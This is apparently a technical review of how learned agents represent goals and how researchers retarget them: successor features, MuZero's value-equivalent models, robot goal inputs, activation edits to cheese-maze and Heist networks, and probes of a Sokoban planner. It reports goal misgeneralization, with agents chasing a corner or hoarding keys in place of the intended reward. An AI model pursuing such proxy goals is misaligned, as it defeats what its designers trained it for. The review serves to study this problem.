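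The network estimates values for a new destination from the ones it practised, so its estimates may be poor for a place unlike any of them. Training also makes the network use g only to the extent that doing so earns more reward. If each training building had just one destination, the robot could recognise the building, go to the usual place and ignore g. A goal-conditioned policy also doesn't have to plan, since it could have memorised separate directions for every destination.

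### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function into one part for what will happen and another for what it is worth. They describe each step by a list of features φ, such as the number of parcels and letters the robot picks up. A list of weights w gives the worth of one unit of each feature, and the reward for a step is φ·w (multiply each feature by its weight and add the results). Because w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum of future rewards:

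Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected future amounts of each feature under that policy, with later amounts counting for less. They depend on the building and the policy, but not on what parcels or letters are worth. If a user replaces w, multiplying ψ(s, a) by the new w gives the value of the old policy under the new goal.

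To get new behaviour as well, the agent stores several policies with their successor features. In each state it calculates Q for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest Q. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement.

Suppose that the robot may enter one room per trip. From the start, a door on the left leads to 8 parcels and a door on the right leads to 8 letters. A corridor ahead leads to a hall with three more rooms, which contain 6 parcels, 6 letters, and 5 of each. The designers have trained one policy with w = (1, 0), which counts only parcels, and another with w = (0, 1), which counts only letters. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, the stored successor features (parcels, letters) are:

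| Action | Then following the parcel policy | Then following the letter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start: left | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Start: right | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| Start: ahead | (6, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Hall: parcel room | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Hall: letter room | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Hall: mixed room | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |

If a user changes w to (1, 0.5), going left is worth 8, going right is worth 4, and going ahead is worth 6. The robot goes left, which is the best choice because the mixed room would be worth only 7.5.

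If the user changes w to (1, 1), the mixed room becomes the best choice, worth 10. A robot that starts in the hall can reach it in one action and will enter it, although neither old policy would. But a robot at the start will go left or right and collect only 8. Going ahead appears to be worth 6, because both old policies would skip the mixed room from the hall. The robot can't find the best route from the stored values, because that route takes two actions in a row that neither old policy would choose.

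Barreto and colleagues proved two results that match this pattern. If the stored successor features are exact, the combined behaviour is never worse than the best of the old policies. It may still fall short of the best possible behaviour, but by no more than

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from the new w to the nearest trained w)

where γ is the discount factor and φ_max is the largest size that the feature list can have. The guarantee is therefore strong only for goals close to ones the agent has trained on.

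They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm with twelve target positions. The arm trained on four of them, and its performance on the other eight improved as well. However, the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already given the arm the features needed to express the test goals. If the delivery robot's features count only parcels and letters, no choice of w will make it prefer heavy parcels to light ones. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the features matches exactly.

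In another test, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up objects. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, and each change began a new task. Over 250 tasks, the agent earned more than twice as much reward on average as an earlier method of reusing old policies. It estimated w from the rewards it received. If an outsider had overwritten w without changing the rewards, further learning would have moved w back towards its old values, just as the underwater vehicle's rules would restore its goal of retreating.

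### Transition models that leave out what the old goal ignored

A robot with a transition model of the building could find the mixed room by searching. But a learned transition model may itself be specialised for the old goal.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without being given the rules of the game. It learns to turn the board or screen into an internal state, to predict the next internal state and reward after each action, and to predict values and promising moves. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), MuZero learns to model the effects of actions only by predicting future rewards, values and policies. It never has to predict the next screen.

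Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe what this kind of training asks of a model. Planners of this type repeatedly update their estimate of a state's value using the rule

new v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

where the policy chooses a and the model predicts the reward r and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. The models can otherwise disagree about what happens.

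Suppose a robot can take corridor X to a room with 3 parcels and 5 letters, or corridor Y to a room with 3 parcels and no letters. If only parcels earn reward, both rooms have the same value, so a model in which both corridors lead to the first room still produces correct updates. If a user then changes the goal to letters, the model predicts 5 letters for either corridor. The search therefore rates X and Y equally, and changing the goal doesn't fix this because the model does not record that Y leads to a room without letters.

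Grimm and colleagues consider this omission an advantage because it leaves more of a network's limited capacity for what matters to the task. They also prove that adding policies and value functions narrows the set of acceptable models until only the true one remains. With five locations, four actions and known rewards, a transition model has 80 free numbers. Four sufficiently different policies and two value functions leave at most 60 undetermined. With the same policies, five value functions leave none. Different goals usually have different value functions, so an agent that trains on many goals should be able to leave out less.

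In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two small control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and on the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions were accurate over a few steps but got worse over longer series, and were worst for series the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

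The team then made MuZero search with its learned model but without its learned values or its learned suggestions about which actions to try. The search still worked to some extent in the pole environment, though much less well than the same search with a perfect model. It failed completely in the other two environments. The team concludes that the learned suggestions save time and also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

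He et al. did not change the goal, but their results suggest that it would be difficult. A new goal usually calls for actions that the old policy avoided, and the model's predictions are worst for those actions. The suggestions that normally steer the search away from those errors would also steer it towards the old goal. An engineer would probably have to retrain the model, the suggestions and the values. The results may not apply to systems that also learn to predict what they will see.

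### What competence at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result for agents that are competent at many goals. By a world model they mean an approximately correct transition model. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
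- The agent sees the full state and follows a goal-conditioned policy.
- A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach B, then reach D", or a choice between such sequences. n must be greater than 1.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate will be off by no more than

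√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501.

The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice. Suppose a sticking door opens on 30% of attempts. An experimenter can ask the robot to try the door 100 times and achieve one of two outcomes, either "it opens at most r times" or "it opens more than r times". The robot commits to an outcome with its first action. As r increases, a competent robot will switch from the second outcome to the first at about 30, which reveals what its policy encodes about the door. The proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small set of such goals.

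The condition that n is greater than 1 matters because an agent can be optimal at every goal concerning only the next state even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

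Competence at many long goals therefore rules out the kind of gap that a model like MuZero's can have after training for a single reward. If the agent can reliably fetch letters, its policy must contain the information about letters. But the theorem does not show that the agent plans with this information, or where in the network it is stored. Very rare events may also be missing from the recovered model.

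The theorem assumes that the agent accepts goals as inputs, so it leaves open whether a competent agent without such an input has an internal goal that someone could find and replace. It does suggest that an engineer could extract the model from a goal-conditioned agent and give it to a separate planner with a different goal, which would reuse the agent's knowledge without editing the agent. The paper leaves methods that would work at a larger scale to future work.

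### Steering towards a picture of the goal

A user can also give a robot its goal as a picture. LeWM, a model built for this, turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how the robot's actions will change that list. A planner uses these predictions to compare many blocks of five actions. It carries out the block whose predicted list is closest to the goal picture's list, then repeats the process. The user can change the goal by supplying another picture.

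Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that this kind of planner can stall even if its predictions are perfect and its search finds the best-scoring block. In their example, the state moves along the curve y = x² towards a goal at (2, 4), and a block of actions can increase x by at most 0.625. The squared distance to the goal is

(x − 2)² + (x² − 4)²

At x = −1.5, this distance is about 15.3. The largest possible step, to x = −0.875, increases it to about 18.7. Every smaller step along the curve also increases it, so the planner never leaves x = −1.5, even though the route ahead leads to the goal.

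The distance to the goal picture acts as a heuristic and, like Manhattan distance, changes automatically with the goal. It can be misleading when a good route first leads away from the goal. A* can recover by continuing to search, but this planner looks only five actions ahead.

Liu and colleagues kept the model and the search, and changed only the planner's target. Their method looks through recorded robot trajectories for a stretch that begins like the current image and ends like the goal. The planner then aims for the image five steps into that stretch. Over four tasks, with 128 trials each, this raised the average success rate from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task, thirty rounds of search towards the final goal did worse than two rounds towards an intermediate target.

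Aiming at a nearer image changes the plan but leaves the goal the same. The experiment shows that a planner can have a working goal input and an adequate transition model and still fail at distant goals. Aiming at a nearer image depends on having recordings that lead towards something like the goal, so it may help less when the goal is unlike anything the recorded robots did.

### Waypoints that a robot can ignore

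Like the hand-built hierarchical planners, some learned robot systems divide a task into smaller parts. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built from an existing robot model, π0.5. A high-level network turns the camera images and the instruction into waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a position for the robot to reach, whether its gripper should be open, and how many steps to take. A low-level network turns the waypoints into movements, but it also receives the images and the instruction.

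To test whether the waypoints mattered, the team replaced the position in each one with the robot's current position. The success rate on a set of long simulated tasks stayed at 91.0%. With everything else fixed, this replacement changed the robot's movements only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise for the low-level network did. Changing the instruction had 158% as much effect as new noise, and changing the main camera image had 281%.

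The low-level network usually didn't need the waypoint's position, because it could work out where to go from the images and the instruction. Rewriting a waypoint would therefore probably leave the robot carrying out its original task, which was set by the instruction.

Xie and colleagues first tried to fix this by feeding the waypoint into every layer of the low-level network. The movements then depended strongly on the waypoint, but the success rate was only 15%. The distance to the waypoint had almost revealed the correct movements during training, so the network had learned to follow the waypoint and rely too little on the camera. In a better version, they added noise to the waypoints during training, sometimes left them out, and blocked the extra connection while the network refined its movements. This system succeeded in 96.2% of trials, and erasing the positions now lowered its success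 rate by 7.4 percentage points.

These results come from one kind of robot system, and the team trained each version only once. They also tested what happens when a waypoint is missing, which is easier than testing whether a different waypoint sends the robot somewhere else. Still, the 15% result shows that making a network more sensitive to its target can destroy its competence.

The timing of a change can matter too. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the objects that two robot models had to pick up. Both models succeeded in every trial when the objects stayed put or moved at the start. When the objects moved after 24 actions, before either gripper had touched anything, the success rates fell to 66.7% and 72.9%. Moving an object does not change the goal, but a robot that continues its old movement after the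 object moves might also respond poorly to a new goal halfway through a task.

### Redirecting a robot from one object to another

An outsider can also edit what the network computes from the goal input without changing the input itself. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports such experiments on MolmoAct2, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers broke its activations down into features, each made of three numbers that vary together. They placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, told the robot to pick up one, and tried to make it reach for the other without changing the picture or the instruction.

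Resampling showed where to intervene. At three places in the network, copying in the activations from a run aimed at the other object turned the robot towards it. The researchers then looked for a few features that would have most of this effect, and tested them in 52 comparisons that they had not used to choose the features:

| Activations edited | What the edit changes | Average number of features | Share of the resampling effect |
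|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction, early in the network | Which object the robot looks for | 2.15 | 83.8% |
| The part of the image that shows the table, in a middle layer | Where the robot perceives each object | 20.4 | 84.6% |
| The point from which the network reads out its action, late in the network | Where the arm should go | 1 | 99.7% |

All three edits can make the arm reach for a banana when the robot is told to reach for an apple, but only the first resembles changing the goal. The second gives the robot a false belief about where things are, and the third changes its plan. This late edit reproduced the effect of resampling most fully, but it would send the arm to the same position even if the banana were no longer there.

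The percentages measure how far the edit shifts the first predicted movement, not how often the robot completes a task. In a stricter test, the researchers applied the edit to the object's name throughout a longer task, in which a real robot had to pick up an object and put it in a basket. They used three pairs of objects, steered the robot from each object in a pair to the other, and placed the objects and the basket at random. In all 60 trials, the robot went for the object it had not been asked for. It grasped that object in 96.7% of trials and put it in the basket in 93.3%. With a more common kind of feature, a single number, it completed the task in 75.0%.

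This is good evidence that an internal edit can redirect a robot while preserving most of its skill, even when the objects are in new places. But the trials do not show how much the edit reduced the robot's skill, because they compared two kinds of feature without comparing the edited robot to one instructed to fetch the other object. The researchers also took the new feature values from instructions that named the other object, so they showed only that they could switch the robot between objects it already knew how to fetch by name. This is a narrower result than giving it a goal that no instruction could express.

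## Two maze networks: moving the target by editing activations

The designers of the robot networks in the last section gave them a goal input. Many networks have no such input, and any goals they have come from training alone. Researchers have redirected two such networks, which find their way through mazes, by editing their activations, but it is less clear that the edits changed a goal.

### How agents learn the wrong goal

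The first maze network comes from the original experiments on goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games and then changed one feature of each game. In CoinRun, an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

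They found the same pattern in three kinds of maze:

- A mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. With twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

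Langosco and his co-authors distinguish the intended objective R, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective R′, which is the reward the agent appears to pursue. To decide whether an agent is pursuing anything, they compare two probabilities for its path τ through the new environment. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the system is a device that nobody has optimised for any reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

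This definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can satisfy it without storing R′ anywhere. In one CoinRun agent, the part that picks the moves had learned to go right, while the value function used in training had learned to favour a particular location.

More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made a large difference. Rohin Shah and others replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere. The added levels must be ones where the two goals lead to different behaviour, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls distinguishing levels. A maze with ten keys and three chests usually distinguishes the goals, but one with three keys and ten chests usually doesn't.

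Designers can also train an agent again for a new goal, but the old goal may survive. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents trained first with one object and then with another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

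P(A before B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained them to have.

Agents still favoured the features of their first object after training on the second. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more strongly and learned less about the second object's shape. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem had chosen it for its colour. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue.

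### A mouse that wants cheese, or a corner, or both

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the cheese-seeking networks from the original experiments. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At every step it receives an image of the whole maze and computes a probability for each move, with no memory of earlier steps. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and occasionally ends up in neither place.

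The researchers first tried to predict these choices. Their mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point, which they call the decision square. In about 5,000 such mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a bit more than a third of the errors. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if:

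- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was long
- the cheese was far from the decision square in a straight line

The mouse's choices depended on more than the length of the walk, so the network was not just trying to reach the cheese quickly. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go even two for cheese farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The predictions fit that account, but they would also fit a single rule that weighs the attraction of the cheese against that of the corner.

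### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers moved the cheese around the maze and found eleven channels that track its position. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere.

They used resampling to test whether these channels affect the mouse's choices. In each of 200 mazes, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect the mouse's choices mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is, although the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

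Another measurement gave weaker support. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, resampling the eleven channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the new values came from mazes with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Resampling eleven randomly chosen other channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that track it, but the difference was small. Averaging over the whole maze may average out large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

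### Moving the target with one number

To redirect the mouse, Mini and colleagues picked a place in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55 and set that one activation to +5.5. They repeated the edit at every step. The mouse often went to the chosen area instead of the real cheese, but sometimes the edit did not redirect it.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. They scored each attempt by the path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the right moves along the direct route:

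path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a target is four steps away and the right moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the path probability is about 0.52. The average path probability over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

These numbers are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A mouse with a 0.647 probability of making the right move at every step would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of following a 20-step route without a wrong or wasted move. At 0.695, the chance would be about 1 in 1,400. The mouse might still arrive after some wandering, which the path probability does not count.

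Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and his co-authors infer that they had not found every part of the network that tracks the cheese. The edits may also have been too crude, because they changed only one number per channel, while real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel.

The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and the edits worked less well for squares farther from its route to the top-right corner. In the comments on the team's original post from March 2023, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one of the researchers roughly estimated that in the largest mazes the edit would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Resampling had the same weakness. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the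 mouse usually still went to the top right.

The mouse's ordinary behaviour helps explain this. It often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner, so a false signal of cheese there should not attract it much either. The edit also does not change whatever attracts the mouse to the corner. The edit raised the path probability at every distance from the usual route, but that probability started lower for more distant squares.

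### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it?

A commenter on the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. If so, editing the channel was like falsifying the delivery robot's directory, and the mouse was still looking for cheese but in the wrong place.

One member of the team replied that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel might trigger a different form of cheese-seeking under different conditions. Another reply was that any motivation must consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation on their own. On this view, one way to change the agent's cheese-seeking is to change where it "thinks" the cheese is.

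The second reply partly redefines the question. A belief and a desire can both consist of simple operations and still respond differently to an edit. The most useful evidence comes from another of the team's experiments. The researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese and without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. If two activations are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 1). Subtracting this vector at the starting square must give the activations for the maze without cheese. This is no longer guaranteed once the mouse has moved, but when the researchers kept subtracting the same vector, the mouse still mostly ignored the cheese.

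The cheese vector could have weakened the mouse's desire for cheese or made it unable to detect the cheese. Three results favour the second explanation:

- In many mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the image. In a few mazes it did not.
- A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A weaker desire for cheese should have made the mouse ignore cheese anywhere.
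- Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more often. A stronger desire should have had some effect, but a mouse that has already detected the cheese gains nothing from a second signal that it is there.

Random changes of similar size made the mouse's moves somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector was not just disrupting the network. These results suggest that the channels work mainly as a belief about where the cheese is. They may also have some other role, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector had a different effect from removing the cheese.

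Letting the mouse discover the truth, as the delivery robot did by reading the sign on the door, would not show whether the edit changed a belief or a goal. The network has no memory and the researchers repeat the edit at every step, so the mouse cannot correct the false signal during the edit and would immediately return to its old behaviour afterwards. A change to the network's weights would last, but it too could alter either a belief or a goal.

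The commenter also objected that people who can edit only an agent's beliefs may be able to control a mouse in a maze, but would struggle to control an agent that makes complicated plans. To get such an agent to put all the red balls in a blue basket, they would have to find a set of false beliefs that happens to produce this behaviour. A member of the team agreed, and did not think retargeting the search would be practical for very advanced AI. The team was more interested in how training shapes what a network pursues.

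Another commenter expected the cheese vector to work in any layer that is still interpreting the image. The first layer where it fails would then show where the network starts to plan its moves. Mini and colleagues did not test whether the network plans at all or just reacts to each image with a learned response.

Their other vector is harder to explain as a belief about cheese. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, described it in a follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (2023). He compared activations for an ordinary maze with those for a version that let the mouse get closer to the extreme top-right corner. Adding the difference drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, and the vector sometimes worked in other mazes too. Adding it also worked in combination with subtracting the cheese vector. But the modified maze gives the mouse more reason to expect a path to the corner, so this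 vector may also encode a belief. Subtracting it did not make the mouse avoid the corner, so an outsider could use these vectors to suppress the attraction of the cheese but not of the corner.

### Three keys and a gem

The cheese network's agent has only one kind of object to seek, so it is hard to separate where an object is from which object the agent wants. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examined a network with several targets. The thesis summary, *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, describes training the network on Heist, the game that Langosco and his co-authors had adapted for their keys-and-chests task. In the full version of Heist, an agent must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one, and open the matching locks to reach a gem.

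The Cape Town researchers used a smaller network than the cheese network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. After training, they put it in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Like the agent that hoarded keys, it kept collecting objects that had been useful only as a means to something else.

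The network has no separate set of channels for each object. As the agent moved towards the end of a corridor, the researchers recorded the network's activations at every step with each of the four objects swapped in. A channel's average activation rose and fell in almost the same way for all four. In two of the later layers, the correlations between objects averaged 0.96 and 0.93. The main difference was that overall activation was higher for some objects than for others.

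One possible explanation was that each channel mixes features for several objects. To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as more features that are easier to tell apart. The new features showed the same pattern, and editing a single one could send the agent to several objects, depending on how strongly the researchers activated it.

Probes could also identify the agent's current target, with up to 99.3% accuracy in one of the middle layers. But the agent normally collects the objects in a fixed order, so a probe could predict the target just from which keys are still in the maze.

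### Adding the same number to a whole layer

If the level of activation indicates the target, changing the level might change the target. The researchers went back to the cross-shaped maze and added one number to every activation in a layer:

| Layer | Number added | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Late (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
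| Earlier (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Earlier (conv2a) | +0.40 | Gem, 12% |
| First (conv1a) | Best value found | Gem, 50% |

The agent could still find its way around, although it more often collected nothing when the added number was very large or very small. Adding a single number was enough to switch its target from the blue key to the green one, which it then chose about as reliably as it ordinarily chose blue. The other two objects were harder to select. The red key required a negative number in one layer and a positive one in another, and the researchers could not tell in advance which numbers would work.

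In their explanation, negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object in an ordinary game, the activations around that object rise to near zero. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next.

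If this explanation is right, the belief-or-desire objection applies here too, because the edit would leave the order of the agent's targets unchanged and make the network respond as if it had already collected the blue key. A maze with no green key would help to test this. An agent that has moved on to the next stage should go for the red key, whereas an agent that now wants the green key would have no particular reason to. The explanation doesn't cover why subtracting a number leads the agent to the red key. The researchers are unsure, but suggest that the signal might wrap around in some way.

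### Edits outside the normal range

No maze that the agent could meet would raise every activation in a layer by the same amount. Edits to single positions in the Heist network also usually needed extreme values to succeed. These values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the channel normally reaches them less than once in a thousand times.

This is probably because the network spreads the information over many channels. If someone edits one channel to indicate that the cheese is on the left while the others still indicate the right, the edited signal has to outweigh the rest. This fits the strengths Mini and colleagues used in the cheese network, which were +5.5 for one channel, +2.3 for seven and +1.0 for all eleven. Even a moderate value can create a combination that never occurs naturally, such as a maze with one piece of cheese in two places.

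Networks sometimes tolerate such edits surprisingly well. In one maze, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly when Turner added the top-right vector at ten times its normal strength, but its choices became incoherent at twenty times. Turner did not know why adding vectors doesn't disrupt the network's other calculations.

An unnatural edit that works reliably may be good enough for someone who only wants to control the agent, but it is poorer evidence about how the network normally selects a target. The later layers were trained on ordinary activations, and that training did not determine how they would respond to extreme ones. The edit may therefore act through a route that plays no part in the agent's usual decisions. An engineer also has little basis for predicting the edit's effect in a new maze, since a value that works in the cross-shaped maze may have a different effect elsewhere.

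### Keeping an agent away from a place

The Cape Town researchers tested their explanation with a less extreme edit. They set the activations for certain regions of the maze to zero, which is close to the value the network produces once the agent has collected the object there. The edit does not block any corridors. When they edited three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth every time. They then moved the objects between the arms, and the agent avoided the edited regions whatever they contained. Editing 13 of a layer's 32 channels was enough to repel the agent every time. Leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by as much as 25%.

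This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the layer-wide edits, because zero is within the normal range. But it does not give the agent a new goal. To send the agent to the green key, an outsider has to find out which arm the key is in and zero the other three, and repeat this if someone moves the key. An agent with the goal "get the green key" would find the key itself. If the outsider zeroes only two arms, the agent will presumably choose between the other two by its old preferences, taking the blue key if it is in one of them.

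The method would also become awkward in a larger maze, because the outsider would have to deal with every other place that might attract the agent without zeroing a region it needs to pass through. Similarly, the delivery robot's owner could make it go to C by convincing it that every other room was empty, but would have to start again for the next delivery.

### Places and objects

The two networks give an outsider different kinds of control:

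| Target | Cheese network | Heist network |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen place | One activation often works, but less well far from the usual route to the top-right corner | Zeroing the alternatives works in a simple maze |
| A kind of object | Only cheese, which an outsider can also make the mouse ignore | The green key reliably, the red key and the gem less so |
| Something training never involved | Not shown | Not shown |

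In the cheese network, the outsider specifies a position and the mouse finds its own way there through a maze it has never seen, so the outsider doesn't have to plan the route. The position isn't tied to any object, though, so to send the mouse to the nearest dead end, the outsider would have to find the dead end first and enter its coordinates. The layer-wide edits to the Heist network are closer to changing a goal in this respect, because the agent still went to the green key when the researchers shuffled the objects between arms. But these edits select from four objects that training had already fixed.

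Neither study compared its edited agent with one trained for the new target from the start. The closest comparison is with a mouse that had real cheese on the target square, and the edited mouse did worse. The Heist results show how often the agent collected each object in a maze without locks, but in an ordinary level, an agent that goes for the green key first would get stuck because it needs the blue key to get through the first door.

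The cheese vector worked on almost all the other cheese-seeking networks Turner tried, apart from one that never went out of its way for cheese. Most of the Heist results come from a copy of the network saved at a single point in training. In copies saved at other points, negative activations still marked the places to visit, but the roles of particular channels had changed. Wentworth expected that engineers would have to retarget an AI system repeatedly during training. With a network like this one, they might have to search for the right channels and numbers again each time.

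## A Sokoban network: a visible plan and a scattered objective

In the maze experiments, researchers moved a network's target without establishing whether the network plans. In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers can read the plan from the activations, follow how the network builds it and make the network take another route, but they have not found a single part that holds its goal.

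### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. A learning agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, earns 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 at every step. If it finishes in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target, it earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points.

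The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers of 32 channels each, and the positions in each channel match the squares of the board. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Unlike the cheese-seeking network, it has a memory, because it carries activations from one move to the next. The DRC agent is model-free, meaning it learned from reward without being given or explicitly taught a transition model.

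Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of a harder set, and the second figure rises to 81.3% if the researchers make it stand still for six steps before its first move. These "thinking steps" give the network more computation but no new information, so the improvement suggests that it uses the extra computation to plan.

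### Reading the plan and changing the route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for direct evidence of planning in another DRC, which they trained themselves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They trained some probes to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, if it ever does, and others to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each probe read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. In the second layer, the box probe had an F1 score above 0.9 for every direction. (F1 measures accuracy, counting both missed and false predictions, and its maximum is 1.) The same kind of probe scored at most 0.31 when it read the square's contents from the board instead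 of the network's activations.

The predictions for all the squares usually combine into connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes appear over the first few ticks, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the level had started, the network formed a different route. In some levels it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the plan for one of them.

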